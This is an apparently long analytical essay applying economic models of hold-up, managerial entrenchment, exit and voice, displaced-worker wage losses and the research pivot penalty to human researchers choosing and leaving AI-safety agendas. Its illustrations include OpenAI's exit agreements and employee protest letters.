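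Suppose each unit of k raises her outside offers by 4, and she earns her outside offer plus half of what she produces above it. A unit is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 to her, so she learns 7 units, and the joint gain rises from 37.5 to 45.5. Under Kessler and Lülfesmann's bargaining rule, the same signal would have no effect, because an outside offer of 4 per unit is less than the 5 she already gets.

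Outside employers must also be able to interpret the signal. Mastering the material would be weak evidence of ability if anyone patient enough could learn it, and few outside employers can judge whether a proof in agent foundations is hard. If the researcher keeps her work private, they get no signal at all. She has good reason to publish clearly if she hopes to impress outsiders, but may prefer not to if she wants to make herself hard to replace.

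### How managers entrench themselves

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) studies company managers who try to make themselves hard to replace. In an invented example, project one is worth 100 under any manager, while project two is worth 95 under the incumbent and 60 under a successor. The employer should choose project one. But if the incumbent starts project two, the employer would lose 35 by replacing her, and she can bargain over that amount. If she gets half, she gains 17.5 that she couldn't have claimed on project one.

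The employer is left with 95 − 17.5 = 77.5 instead of 100. Of the 22.5 it loses, 5 is wasted and 17.5 goes to the incumbent. The waste can be much larger than her gain. If project two were worth only 70 with her in charge, she would still gain 5 by choosing it, and 30 would be wasted.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, managers choose how much to invest as well as where. At the level of investment that is best for shareholders, the last dollar invested brings in one dollar under the incumbent but would bring in only 80 cents under a successor who is 20% less productive with the same assets. Each extra dollar therefore widens the gap between what the firm earns under the incumbent and what it would earn under the successor, and the incumbent's pay rises with that gap. She invests past the best level because she is spending shareholders' money, and only her own shareholding restrains her.

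The board can't undo this afterwards because, once it has spent the money, the incumbent is the best person to run what it bought. Entrenchment therefore requires investments that the employer can't easily reverse or resell. It also requires a board that can't judge the investment in advance or that happens to agree with the manager's strategy.

An employer that understands the danger may even refuse a good project. If project two were worth 105 under the incumbent, it would be the better choice, but she could bargain for half of 45, leaving the employer only 82.5. Shleifer and Vishny note that the problem arises because she can't promise not to use her position. The employer then faces hold-up, since it pays for the investment and she claims part of the return.

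A researcher who cares somewhat about her employer's interests might still choose project two. If she valued each unit of the employer's gain at 0.6 of a unit of her own, she would rate project one at 60 and project two at 17.5 + 0.6 × 77.5 = 64. She would choose project one only if she valued each unit of the employer's gain at more than about 0.78 of her own.

### Notation, documentation and hiring

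Shleifer and Vishny meant the model to apply to anyone who values their job. Their examples include a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) modelled managers below the top of a company who act to make a sale of their division less likely. The head of a research team that her employer might close is in a similar position.

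A researcher could entrench herself by stating her results in symbols and definitions of her own, which a successor may need months to understand. New problems often need new notation, though, and people exploring an idea rarely stop to make it readable. Her response when a colleague asks for an explanation is probably better evidence of her motives than the notation itself.

Undocumented methods raise the same difficulty. In the invented case, suppose that writing up project two would take time worth 5 and raise the project's value under a successor from 60 to 85. This would reduce the gap from 35 to 10 and the incumbent's bargaining gain from 17.5 to 5, so she has a selfish reason to put off the write-up. But the document is worth nothing while she stays. If the chance of her leaving is below 20%, the expected benefit is less than 25 × 0.2 = 5, and even a perfectly loyal researcher should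 spend the time on something else.

Shleifer and Vishny doubt that managers can entrench themselves by hiring, because a successor can dismiss the new staff. But they describe how a manager can win the loyalty of valuable employees with unwritten promises, so that some would leave if she did. Their example is the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. A research lead who recruits people trained only in her own methods could become hard to remove for the same reason. She might also end up choosing most of the people qualified to review her agenda.

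The incumbent might make all these choices out of conviction. People who believe in an agenda look for recruits who share the belief, and they prefer the project they think is better. If she sincerely values project two at 110, she will choose it without considering her bargaining position. Shleifer and Vishny concede that it would be extremely hard to disprove the view that managers simply pick the projects they like.

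### When to expect too little skill or too much

The formula k = bs/q covers both problems. If the researcher's share of the return stays at one half, how much she learns depends on her share of the cost. If she bears all of it, she learns 5 units, which is too few. If she bears half, she learns the right number, 10. If she bears a quarter and nobody stops her, she learns 20 units, which produce 200 and cost 200, so the joint gain is zero. She is 50 better off and her employer is 50 worse off.

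Shleifer and Vishny distinguish their managers from the victims of hold-up because the managers invest other people's money. A graduate student who teaches herself an agenda in the hope of a job at the one laboratory that pursues it makes most of the investment herself, and she should hesitate. The head of an established team, who learns on salary and decides what the team works on, has less reason to hesitate. The same person could be in both positions at different points in her career.

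The risks of hold-up and entrenchment also depend on how easily the researcher and the employer can replace each other. A researcher who can move to another group on the same agenda faces little risk of hold-up. Entrenchment is unlikely if the employer could soon hire someone equally good, because the researcher then has nothing to bargain with. In a small field there may be only one employer and one expert, which makes both problems possible. The outcome then depends largely on who chooses the work. The researcher can steer the budget towards her own strengths if she chooses the work and nobody else understands it well enough to object, but not if a manager assigns it.

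Some remedies for hold-up make entrenchment easier. Acemoglu suggests that a firm could encourage learning by giving the worker control of important assets, which is close to what an entrenching manager wants. But some entrenchment may also be useful because it makes an owner's promise of deferred pay believable, according to the abstract of *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment*. Shleifer and the economist Lawrence Summers similarly argued that owners can commit to keeping unwritten promises to staff by entrenching managers the staff trust.

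Employers can limit entrenchment by rationing budgets, which lets them see some results before a manager invests more, though it also holds back good projects. Severance pay can also help, because a manager who loses little by leaving has less reason to make herself indispensable. In *Contract Length and Severance Pay*, Vladimirov finds that longer contracts cost more to end, but their severance protection can discourage managers from trying to avoid replacement. For a research group, the equivalent might be a guaranteed year of pay, or a post on another team, for anyone whose agenda closes.

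There is very little direct evidence on research organizations. Shleifer and Vishny rely on studies of companies, such as the finding that buyers in mergers often lose market value when they announce a bid, but that loss could reflect an honest mistake rather than entrenchment. The evidence for hold-up comes from apprentices, business students and farmers. None of these works examines a research group, which has no share price and whose output may take years to judge.

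## Theory and tests of exit, voice and loyalty

In the bargaining models, a researcher uses the possibility of leaving to get better pay. She could also use it to argue that her group is working on the wrong problem, or she could leave without saying anything. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, association or state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or press for improvement, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives them time to protest.

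Hirschman got the idea for his theory from the railways in Nigeria. They performed badly, but few people demanded reform, because the angriest freight customers had moved their goods to private truckers. Lowenstein (2025) suggests that Federal Express similarly protected the US post office by taking the customers with the most urgent business, and that Cuba tolerated some emigration because it reduced the risk of unrest. Hirschman (1994) wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers left. They had noticed the decline first and would have complained the most.

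Yet protest also depends on the possibility of leaving, because a manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who will stay whatever happens. Lowenstein points out that partners in a business or a marriage argue knowing that either could leave, even if neither mentions it.

### How a divided team becomes unanimous

In a hypothetical team of twelve researchers, six support the team's agenda and six doubt it. In each group, three have mainly general skills and three have mainly agenda-specific skills. A supporter would give up $20,000 a year to keep doing this work, while a doubter would give up $20,000 a year to avoid it. Leaving the agenda costs $10,000 a year in pay for someone with general skills and $40,000 for someone with agenda-specific skills. Each researcher's stake in the agenda is the pay they would lose by leaving, plus $20,000 for a supporter or minus $20,000 for a doubter.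 Anyone with a negative stake leaves.

| Three researchers in each row | Value of the work | Pay lost by leaving | Stake | Stake if outside pay rises by $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters, general skills** | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| **Supporters, agenda-specific skills** | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| **Doubters, general skills** | −$20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | already gone |
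| **Doubters, agenda-specific skills** | −$20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |

The three doubters with general skills leave at once. Supporters now make up two thirds of the team instead of half, and so do people with agenda-specific skills, so the team is both more committed and less able to leave. If other employers then raise their pay by $25,000, the remaining doubters leave too, and all six remaining researchers support the agenda. Nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe, but a funder who visited before and after might think the doubters had lost the argument.

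These departures also make it hard to study the link between skills and support for the agenda. Suppose someone surveys the nine researchers who remain after the first three leave. All three with general skills support the agenda, but only three of the six with agenda-specific skills do. Specialized staff therefore look more sceptical, although skills and opinions were unrelated in the original team. A survey that leaves out former staff could hide a real tendency for specialists to defend their agenda, or even suggest the reverse.

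A doubter with general skills might try to change the agenda before leaving. Staying costs her $10,000 a year. Suppose she argues for one year and leaves if she fails. If she succeeds, she no longer minds the work, and for the next five years she is $10,000 a year better off than she would be elsewhere. The attempt is worth making if her chance of success is above one in five.

Some loyalty encourages protest. If she would give up $5,000 a year to stay with her colleagues, the year of arguing costs her only $5,000 and success is worth $75,000, so arguing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in fifteen. But if she values their company at $15,000 a year, she will stay even if she loses the argument. Her manager then has no reason to fear that she will leave, so her protest loses the force that a threat to leave would give it.

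Researchers who doubt the agenda but have skills specific to it will stay in any case, at least until outside pay rises. Arguing is their only way to get better work, but they can't back up their arguments by threatening to leave. The theory doesn't settle whether people in this position speak up or keep quiet.

### Neglect as a fourth response

Hirschman's scheme left little room for people who stay and stop trying. Rusbult and Zembrodt (1983) sorted people's responses to dissatisfaction in romantic relationships into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect, which meant passively letting the relationship get worse. Participants judged exit and voice to be active, and loyalty and neglect to be more passive. They considered voice and loyalty constructive, and exit and neglect destructive.

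Dan Farrell applied the same four categories to jobs. An employee who neglects a job might arrive late, make more mistakes or lose interest. A researcher could presumably neglect an agenda by continuing to produce papers on it after she has stopped thinking hard about it. Loyalty in this research means waiting quietly and hopefully for things to improve, which is narrower than Hirschman's meaning, since his loyal member may be the one who complains.

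Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, tried to predict which response employees choose from how satisfied they were before the trouble began, how much they had invested in the job, and how good their alternatives were. They defined investment as anything employees would lose by leaving, including friends at work, unvested retirement funds and training they couldn't use elsewhere. They expected investment to encourage voice and loyalty, and good alternatives to encourage exit and voice.

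Agenda-specific skills should therefore affect voice in two opposing ways. They increase what a researcher has invested, which should make her speak up more, and they worsen her alternatives, which should make her speak up less. Both effects should make her less likely to leave.

### Tests on employees and students

Rusbult and colleagues sent questionnaires to 864 randomly chosen union members at a large communications company in 1983, and 473 replied. The table gives the strength of each relationship with the other two predictors held constant. A value of 0.28 means that employees scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on voice if their alternatives were one standard deviation better.

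| | Exit | Voice | Loyalty | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | −0.43 | not significant | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| **Investment** | −0.12 | 0.16 | not significant | −0.12 |
| **Alternatives** | 0.23 | 0.28 | not significant | not significant |
| **Share of variation explained** | 34% | 8% | 12% | 3% |

Suppose a researcher's skills become more specialized, so that her investment rises by one standard deviation and her alternatives worsen by the same amount. Taken literally, these figures imply that her tendency to leave would fall by 0.35 standard deviations and her tendency to speak up by 0.11. But the three predictors explained very little of the variation in voice, and investment was associated with more voice only among men. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether investment makes people speak up or whether people who speak up and get their way stay longer and invest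 more.

In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery found that US federal employees surveyed in 1979 who had more invested in their jobs tended towards voice and loyalty and away from exit and neglect.

Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect but less realistic. Rusbult and colleagues asked 128 students to imagine working for a supervisor who had begun to give arbitrary instructions. An attractive job offer raised their average score for exit from 2.44 to 5.65 on a nine-point scale. Two years of service instead of two months lowered the exit score only from 4.29 to 3.80. The offer also raised voice slightly, from 6.21 to 6.75. Length of service had no reliable effect on voice overall, but long service encouraged it when the imagined employee had previously been happy in the job. By analogy, a specialist who has recently lost faith in an agenda may be more likely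 to object than one who never liked it.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles the choice between agendas, because it varied the kind of training and let people change tasks without changing employer. Eighty students worked for two hours in a simulated newsroom. Half learned to decode reporters' shorthand, which was their actual task, and half read a general description of newsroom work. Over three sessions the work became harder and the supervisor's comments harsher. By the end the supervisor wrote "This was pretty poor, and the story wasn't that hard" and asked whether the student was awake.

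Specific training did not reliably change how inclined the students were to leave or complain. It reduced only neglect, from 2.58 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. A better-paid alternative task had a much larger effect, raising exit from 2.86 to 4.18. At the end, each student chose a memo to send to the supervisor. Of the 40 with specific training, 11 asked to transfer, 13 asked for changes, 9 said they were content and 7 said they had lost enthusiasm. The figures for the 40 with general training were 13, 10, 4 and 13. The specific training consisted of ten minutes' reading, so its small effect on leaving is weak evidence about people who have spent years on an agenda.

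### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employers can also penalize people financially for speaking after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. A researcher could therefore leave quietly at no extra cost, as the Nigerian freight customers did, but might lose a great deal of money by explaining why she left.

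OpenAI withdrew the terms within about a week. CNBC saw a memo in which the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. The company also released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual. So Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

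OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement included in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents with the signatures of Altman and other executives cast doubt on the second claim. Even if the first claim is true, it doesn't show that the agreements had no effect, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

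It is hard to tell how much criticism the agreements prevented. Soon afterwards, a group of current and former staff publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint, about a Microsoft product test, which Microsoft denied. The signers may have had other complaints they were unable to voice, or they may have had little to add. Twelve former employees spoke out in a court filing in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, so he still had an interest in the matter after leaving OpenAI.

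### Protest without leaving

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) while still in their jobs. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. This was a milder request than the call to slow AI development that Gold (2026) described in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately or to drop a research agenda.

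Many of them probably risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies expressed support. The signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

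The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted a count comparing signatures with employee numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. The other employees might have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter, and many probably didn't work on research, so their silence can't be counted as either support for their employers or opposition.

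### A resignation before the equity vested

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that his equity would have vested in another two months, so he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

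Coxon worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and not on an alignment agenda. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he left the industry altogether, giving up the employers who would pay most for that experience. His announcement on X had more than 115 million views within days. Hirschman had noticed the same combination of exit and voice in the hippies, whose withdrawal from society was so spectacular that it came close to voice.

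Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly with Coxon and stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Such statements could embarrass an employer, so they are some evidence that senior staff can speak frankly. They are weaker evidence about whether researchers will criticize their own agendas, because believing that alignment is unsolved is also a reason to fund more alignment research.

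Public cases like these prove that some people will speak or leave despite a financial cost, but not how common that is. A handful of resignations would be compatible with either 50 or 2,000 employees having private doubts at a company of Anthropic's size. People who leave without giving a reason are nearly as hard to count as those who stay and say nothing.

The vesting date that Coxon described could support a better test. A new employee who leaves in the fifth month loses equity that she would keep if she left in the seventh, while the merits of her work change little between the two. If staff became noticeably more critical in anonymous surveys just after the date, financial interest would be a likely reason for their earlier restraint. Newcomers also learn about their employer during those months, so the comparison would need staff with similar experience but different vesting dates.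 Even then, it would measure loyalty to the company rather than to a research agenda, since an employee can usually change agendas there and keep her equity.

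## Wage records of workers who change employer or occupation

A researcher's stake in an agenda depends on what she could earn outside it, which nobody can observe while she stays. Economists have estimated a similar loss for ordinary workers by following their pay after they lost a job. They study displaced workers, who lost their jobs because a plant closed or a firm shed much of its workforce, and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. Comparing only each worker's pay before and after would leave out any raises she might have received if she had stayed. Economists focus on closures and large layoffs because, in other cases, employers may dismiss their weakest staff, who would have fallen behind anywhere.

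Suppose two welders each earn $30,000 a year, and one loses his job when his plant closes. Five years later he earns $26,000, while the other, who kept his job, earns $33,000. The estimated cost of displacement is the $7,000 difference between their annual earnings, rather than the $4,000 drop in the first welder's pay.

### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses administrative records of quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's employees. The sample was limited to people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Between 1980 and 1986, 9,568 of them left their firms and 14,028 stayed. The records didn't give reasons for leaving, so Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at people whose firms had shrunk by more than 30% from their late-1970s peak.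 Few of these people are likely to have lost their jobs through poor performance.

Six years after leaving, the workers from shrinking firms still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former pay. They recovered little after the third year. Workers who left healthier firms lost about half as much at first and caught up within three to five years, probably because more of them had resigned. In the version published in 1993, Jacobson and colleagues reported that the losses depended only slightly on age and sex.

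The workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left. If Jacobson and colleagues had used only the final year as their baseline, their estimate of lost earnings would have been nearly 50% smaller. The same mistake would be easy to make with a research group whose budget shrinks for several years before it closes.

The loss also depended on where people found work next.

| Long-term loss of earnings | Left a manufacturing job | Left a non-manufacturing job |
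|---|---|---|
| **New job in the same detailed industry** | 20% | 18% |
| **Different industry, same sector** | 18% | 22% |
| **Other sector** | 38% | 34% |

Workers who moved between manufacturing and the rest of the economy lost nearly twice as much, although the 34% figure is imprecise because few people moved into manufacturing. The move itself may not account for all of the difference, since workers who had to look outside their old sector may have been the hardest to place. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that losses would have been about 30% smaller if the labour market throughout Pennsylvania had been as strong as Philadelphia's, so a weak local economy explains only part of them.

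These figures cover only people who earned some wages in Pennsylvania in every calendar year. They exclude the long-term unemployed, but also people who retired, became self-employed or took a good job in another state.

### Employer, industry or occupation

Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, found that workers in the US Displaced Worker Surveys lost more pay by switching industry if they had more experience and longer service before displacement. Among those who stayed in their industry, years of service with the old employer raised pay at the new one about as much as current service appears to raise pay for people who haven't lost their jobs. Much of the skill that looked firm-specific was therefore still valuable at other firms in the same industry.

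Parent, in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on layoffs. He used two American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, one covering 1979 to 1991 and the other 1981 to 1987. Robert Topel had earlier estimated that ten years with one employer raised pay by about 25%. When Parent also took account of a worker's years in the industry, the effect of years with the employer almost vanished, though the result varied between occupations. On his estimates, an engineer who had spent ten years at one firm would earn about the same as one who had spent five years at each of two firms in the same industry.

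Training seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Sector-Specific On-the-Job Training*, which used the first of those surveys, young workers trained in an industry were less likely to leave it when they changed jobs, even if an earlier employer had trained them.

But industry is a rough guide to someone's work. An accountant who moves from a steelworks to a hospital changes industry and remains an accountant. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, cite work by Kambourov and Manovskii among the evidence that specific skills may belong more to an occupation than to a firm. Occupation titles can mislead too, because some changes of title hardly alter the work. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, rated American jobs on four basic skills and found that large wage losses were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with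 a change of industry or occupation title. In the moves that led to these losses, the new job also required much less skill than the old one.

### Measuring the distance between jobs

Gathmann and Schönberg measured how far apart two occupations are by comparing the tasks people perform in them. They began with a German survey of about 30,000 employees, run four times between 1979 and 1999, which asked people which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, selling, teaching or planning. For each of 64 occupations, they calculated the share of men who performed each task. For example, 91.4% of teachers taught or trained others, compared with 34.3% of bakers.

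Each occupation then had a list of 19 shares. If *q* is a task's share in one occupation and *r* is its share in another, the distance between the two is

distance = 1 − (sum of *q* × *r*) / √(sum of *q*² × sum of *r*²),

where each sum runs over all the tasks. The distance is 0 if the two occupations use tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no task in common. Paper and pulp processing was only 0.002 away from printing and typesetting, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were the furthest apart. The task shares take the place of the weights in Lazear's model, which nobody can observe directly.

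Gathmann and Schönberg then used the social security records of more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001, keeping men in West Germany who had started work in 1975 or later. They assumed that a man who changed occupation carried over a share of his experience roughly equal to one minus the distance between the two occupations. Five years in an occupation 0.3 away would count as 3.5 years in the new one.

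For university graduates who had lost their jobs in plant closures, each year of this transferable experience was worth about 2.3% in pay, and each year in the exact occupation was worth a further 1%, which they lost with any change of occupation. A graduate who changed occupation after being displaced at ten years would therefore lose about 10% however similar the new occupation was, plus a share of another 23%, which was larger the more the two occupations differed. Gathmann and Schönberg put the total loss at 12.3% for a move closer than 90% of those they observed, and at 30.1% for a move more distant than 90% of them.

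Gathmann and Schönberg calculated these losses from average effects and didn't observe them in two comparable groups of graduates. A plant closure forces a man to leave his job, but he still has some choice about where he goes. When they used a statistical method meant to correct for that choice, the results for displaced workers were noisy, and transferable experience mattered less for the small group of graduates. In the version published in 2010, which is more favourable to the theory, they attribute up to 52% of wage growth to skills of this kind.

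Men who changed occupation moved to more similar work than they would have by chance, and graduates moved shorter distances between occupations as they gained experience. They may have been protecting their skills or staying with tasks they liked. Gathmann and Schönberg argue that taste can't be the whole explanation because a man's old pay predicted his new pay better after a short move than after a long one. If men were simply choosing tasks they enjoyed, some would have accepted lower pay for a similar job, which should have weakened the link between old and new pay after short moves. So skill probably matters, but their argument doesn't show how much taste also matters.

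### Distances between research agendas

The same formula would work for research agendas if someone asked researchers which tasks they perform. The shares below are invented.

| Share of researchers who do each task | Interpretability | Evaluations | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write software** | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| **Design tests of models** | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| **Analyse a network's internals** | 90% | 10% | 0% |
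| **Prove theorems** | 10% | 0% | 90% |

For interpretability and evaluations, the products of the shares add up to 0.81 + 0.27 + 0.09 + 0 = 1.17. The squared shares add up to 1.72 and 1.63, so the distance is 1 − 1.17/√(1.72 × 1.63), or about 0.30. Agent foundations is 0.85 from interpretability and 0.92 from evaluations. By this measure, four years in interpretability would count as 2.8 years on an evaluation team but only about seven months in agent foundations.

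The distance depends heavily on the list of tasks. Two rival theory agendas in which everyone proves theorems would appear identical, even if the definitions used in one were useless in the other. A survey would have to ask about particular methods and concepts as well as broad activities, or the distance could be calculated from what researchers publish and cite. The formula also gives the same distance in both directions, although a mathematician may learn to program more easily than a programmer learns to prove new theorems. Because it compares only proportions, it can't distinguish a demanding job from an easy one with the same mix of tasks. Poletaev and Robinson's results suggest that moving between two such jobs can be expensive for the worker.

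### Lost skill or a lost match

Displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who found a job in the same detailed industry still lost 20% of their earnings, which is hard to explain by a loss of industry-specific skills. Carrington and Fallick give several other explanations in *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*. The worker may have lost an unusually good match with an employer, or a job at a firm that paid everyone well. Some firms pay long-serving staff more than they produce, as a reward for staying. New employers may also take the job loss as a sign of low ability.

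*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) separated two of these explanations using records of workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession. Suppose a worker would typically earn $30 an hour and her employer pays a premium of 5% over the average. That premium brings her wage to $31.50. If she earns $35, the other $3.50 comes from the match between her and that employer. Lost employer premiums explained only 17% of the long-term earnings losses. Of the displaced workers, 70% moved to employers whose premiums were at least as high, but their hourly pay still fell substantially. Lost matches explained more than half of the fall in wages.

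This is compatible with Parent's results. A match can be good from the first day, so a worker may lose a lot of pay when the job ends even if each extra year of service had added almost nothing. Pay records may not fully separate a good match from skills that only one employer can use, because both raise a worker's pay in one job. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' pay grew no faster than it would have in their old jobs. This is some evidence against lost skill, because workers rebuilding lost skills would normally be expected to catch up.

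Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) cite studies in which workers still earned 10% to 15% less than expected fifteen years after displacement. Why the losses last remains an open question, and they list both mismatched skills and lost employer premiums among the explanations.

A research partnership can also be a match. If Wentworth is right about how much his whiteboard sessions with Lorell help him, he could lose much of his output by moving to another group working on the same agenda, even if he kept all his skills.

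### From these workers to researchers

The wage studies suggest that skills are tied more to the kind of work than to the employer. An interpretability engineer should therefore keep more of her skills by joining an interpretability team at another company than by moving to the evaluation team at her own. She could still lose something by changing employer, since she may leave behind colleagues with whom she worked unusually well.

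The size of these losses is much less certain for researchers. Gathmann and Schönberg used only 64 occupational categories, which are too broad to show most moves between agendas. The most common change of occupation among their graduates was between engineering and chemistry or physics, and someone who moved from interpretability to evaluations might not appear to have changed occupation. Their records also capped pay at a ceiling that almost a quarter of graduates reached, so they had to estimate salaries above it statistically.

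Many of the Pennsylvanians lost their jobs in a severe recession, when other employers had little use for their experience. Programmers and mathematicians may have much better offers outside their agenda, and the higher pay can hide a loss of skill. If an agent-foundations researcher doubled her salary by joining an investment firm, her wage record would show only a gain, even if she never used her agenda-specific skills again and would rather have kept her old job.

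## Publication and grant records of scientists who change subject

When a scientist changes subject but stays in research, her papers and grant applications record lost skill more directly than her pay does. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues examined this record for tens of millions of papers. They used the journals each paper cites to detect pivots, which are researchers' moves away from the subjects of their earlier work.

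### Measuring a pivot

For each new paper, they counted the references to each journal. They did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, then compared the two counts using the formula Gathmann and Schönberg used for occupations, with journals in place of tasks.

Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B three times and an unfamiliar journal, C, four times. Only B appears in both lists, so the formula's numerator is 40 × 3 = 120. The denominator is √(30² + 40²) × √(3² + 4²) = 50 × 5 = 250, and the pivot size is 1 − 120/250 = 0.52. If she had cited A three times and B four times, the pivot size would have been 0. A paper that cited only C would have scored 1. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the individual scores.

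Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One, who had mostly published on statistical models of urban crime, scored 0.95 after turning to forecasting the spread of the virus. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza, scored 0.51 after turning to a COVID-19 vaccine. The third had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18.

The crime modeller probably took a good deal of mathematics along, so a large pivot doesn't always mean a large loss of skill. Journals, like broad tasks, can also be too coarse to separate two agendas. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist can appear to change subject just by citing this year's conference papers instead of last year's. Pivots would be hard to measure this way for alignment researchers who publish mainly at conferences or on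 web forums.

### Larger pivots, fewer hits

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. They sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size and compared the smallest pivots with the largest. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 1.07 million preprints, papers released before a journal accepts them.

| | Lowest-pivot papers | Highest-pivot papers |
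|---|---|---|
| **Share that became hits** | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| **Average citations, compared with the field** | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| **Average citation rank in the field** | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| **Preprints published within five years** | nearly all | about two thirds |

The preprint figures suggest that the first row understates the gap, since that row leaves out papers that never reached a journal. If only two thirds of the highest-pivot papers get published, and an unpublished paper can't be a hit, the 2.2% hit rate falls to about 1.5%. Hill and colleagues describe this as a reduction of two thirds, but their formula gives a reduction of one third.

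Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits in 93.5% of the 153 fields that had enough papers to check. The ten exceptions accounted for only 0.18% of papers. The three largest exceptions were branches of computing, where the conference problem is worst, but the bigger computing fields showed the usual penalty. In 91.3% of patent classes, patents further from an inventor's previous work were also less likely to be among the most cited.

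Citations are an imperfect measure of value. A paper that persuades a dozen people to abandon a hopeless approach may be worth more than one that a hundred people cite in passing. Hill and colleagues tried two measures that don't depend on other scientists' citations. They found that later patents were less likely to draw on high-pivot papers, and that a company's share price rose less when it won a high-pivot patent. Those results make it harder to dismiss the penalty as a product of academic fashion, but patents and share prices would reflect little of the value of a theorem about self-modifying agents.

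High-pivot papers also tended to cite unusual combinations of journals, so some of their value could appear later, in work by people who follow up an odd connection. Evaluator 1 (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft, wrote in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* that Hill and colleagues had neglected such benefits. The reviewer also asked whether the timing of rewards could explain the penalty. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, so a short delay in recognition doesn't explain it.

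### Comparing researchers with themselves

Researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't. If weaker researchers pivot more often, papers by people who pivot would do worse even if pivoting did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's high-pivot papers with the same person's low-pivot papers, using 3.7 million records from 2005 to 2010.

Across all those records, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points. Among papers by the same researcher, the drop was 4.1 points, so differences between researchers accounted for a little under half of the overall drop. In a separate sample of papers from 2010, that share was about a third.

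These figures are percentage-point changes over the whole pivot scale, and few moves go that far. When a scientist publishes in a new broad field, the average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. At 4.1 points for the full scale, that increase lowers the chance of a hit by about 0.8 of a point, or one fewer hit in every 120 papers. Hill and colleagues estimate that such a switch lowers the chance by about 2 points, or 40% of the usual chance of a hit, but their estimate doesn't hold the researcher constant.

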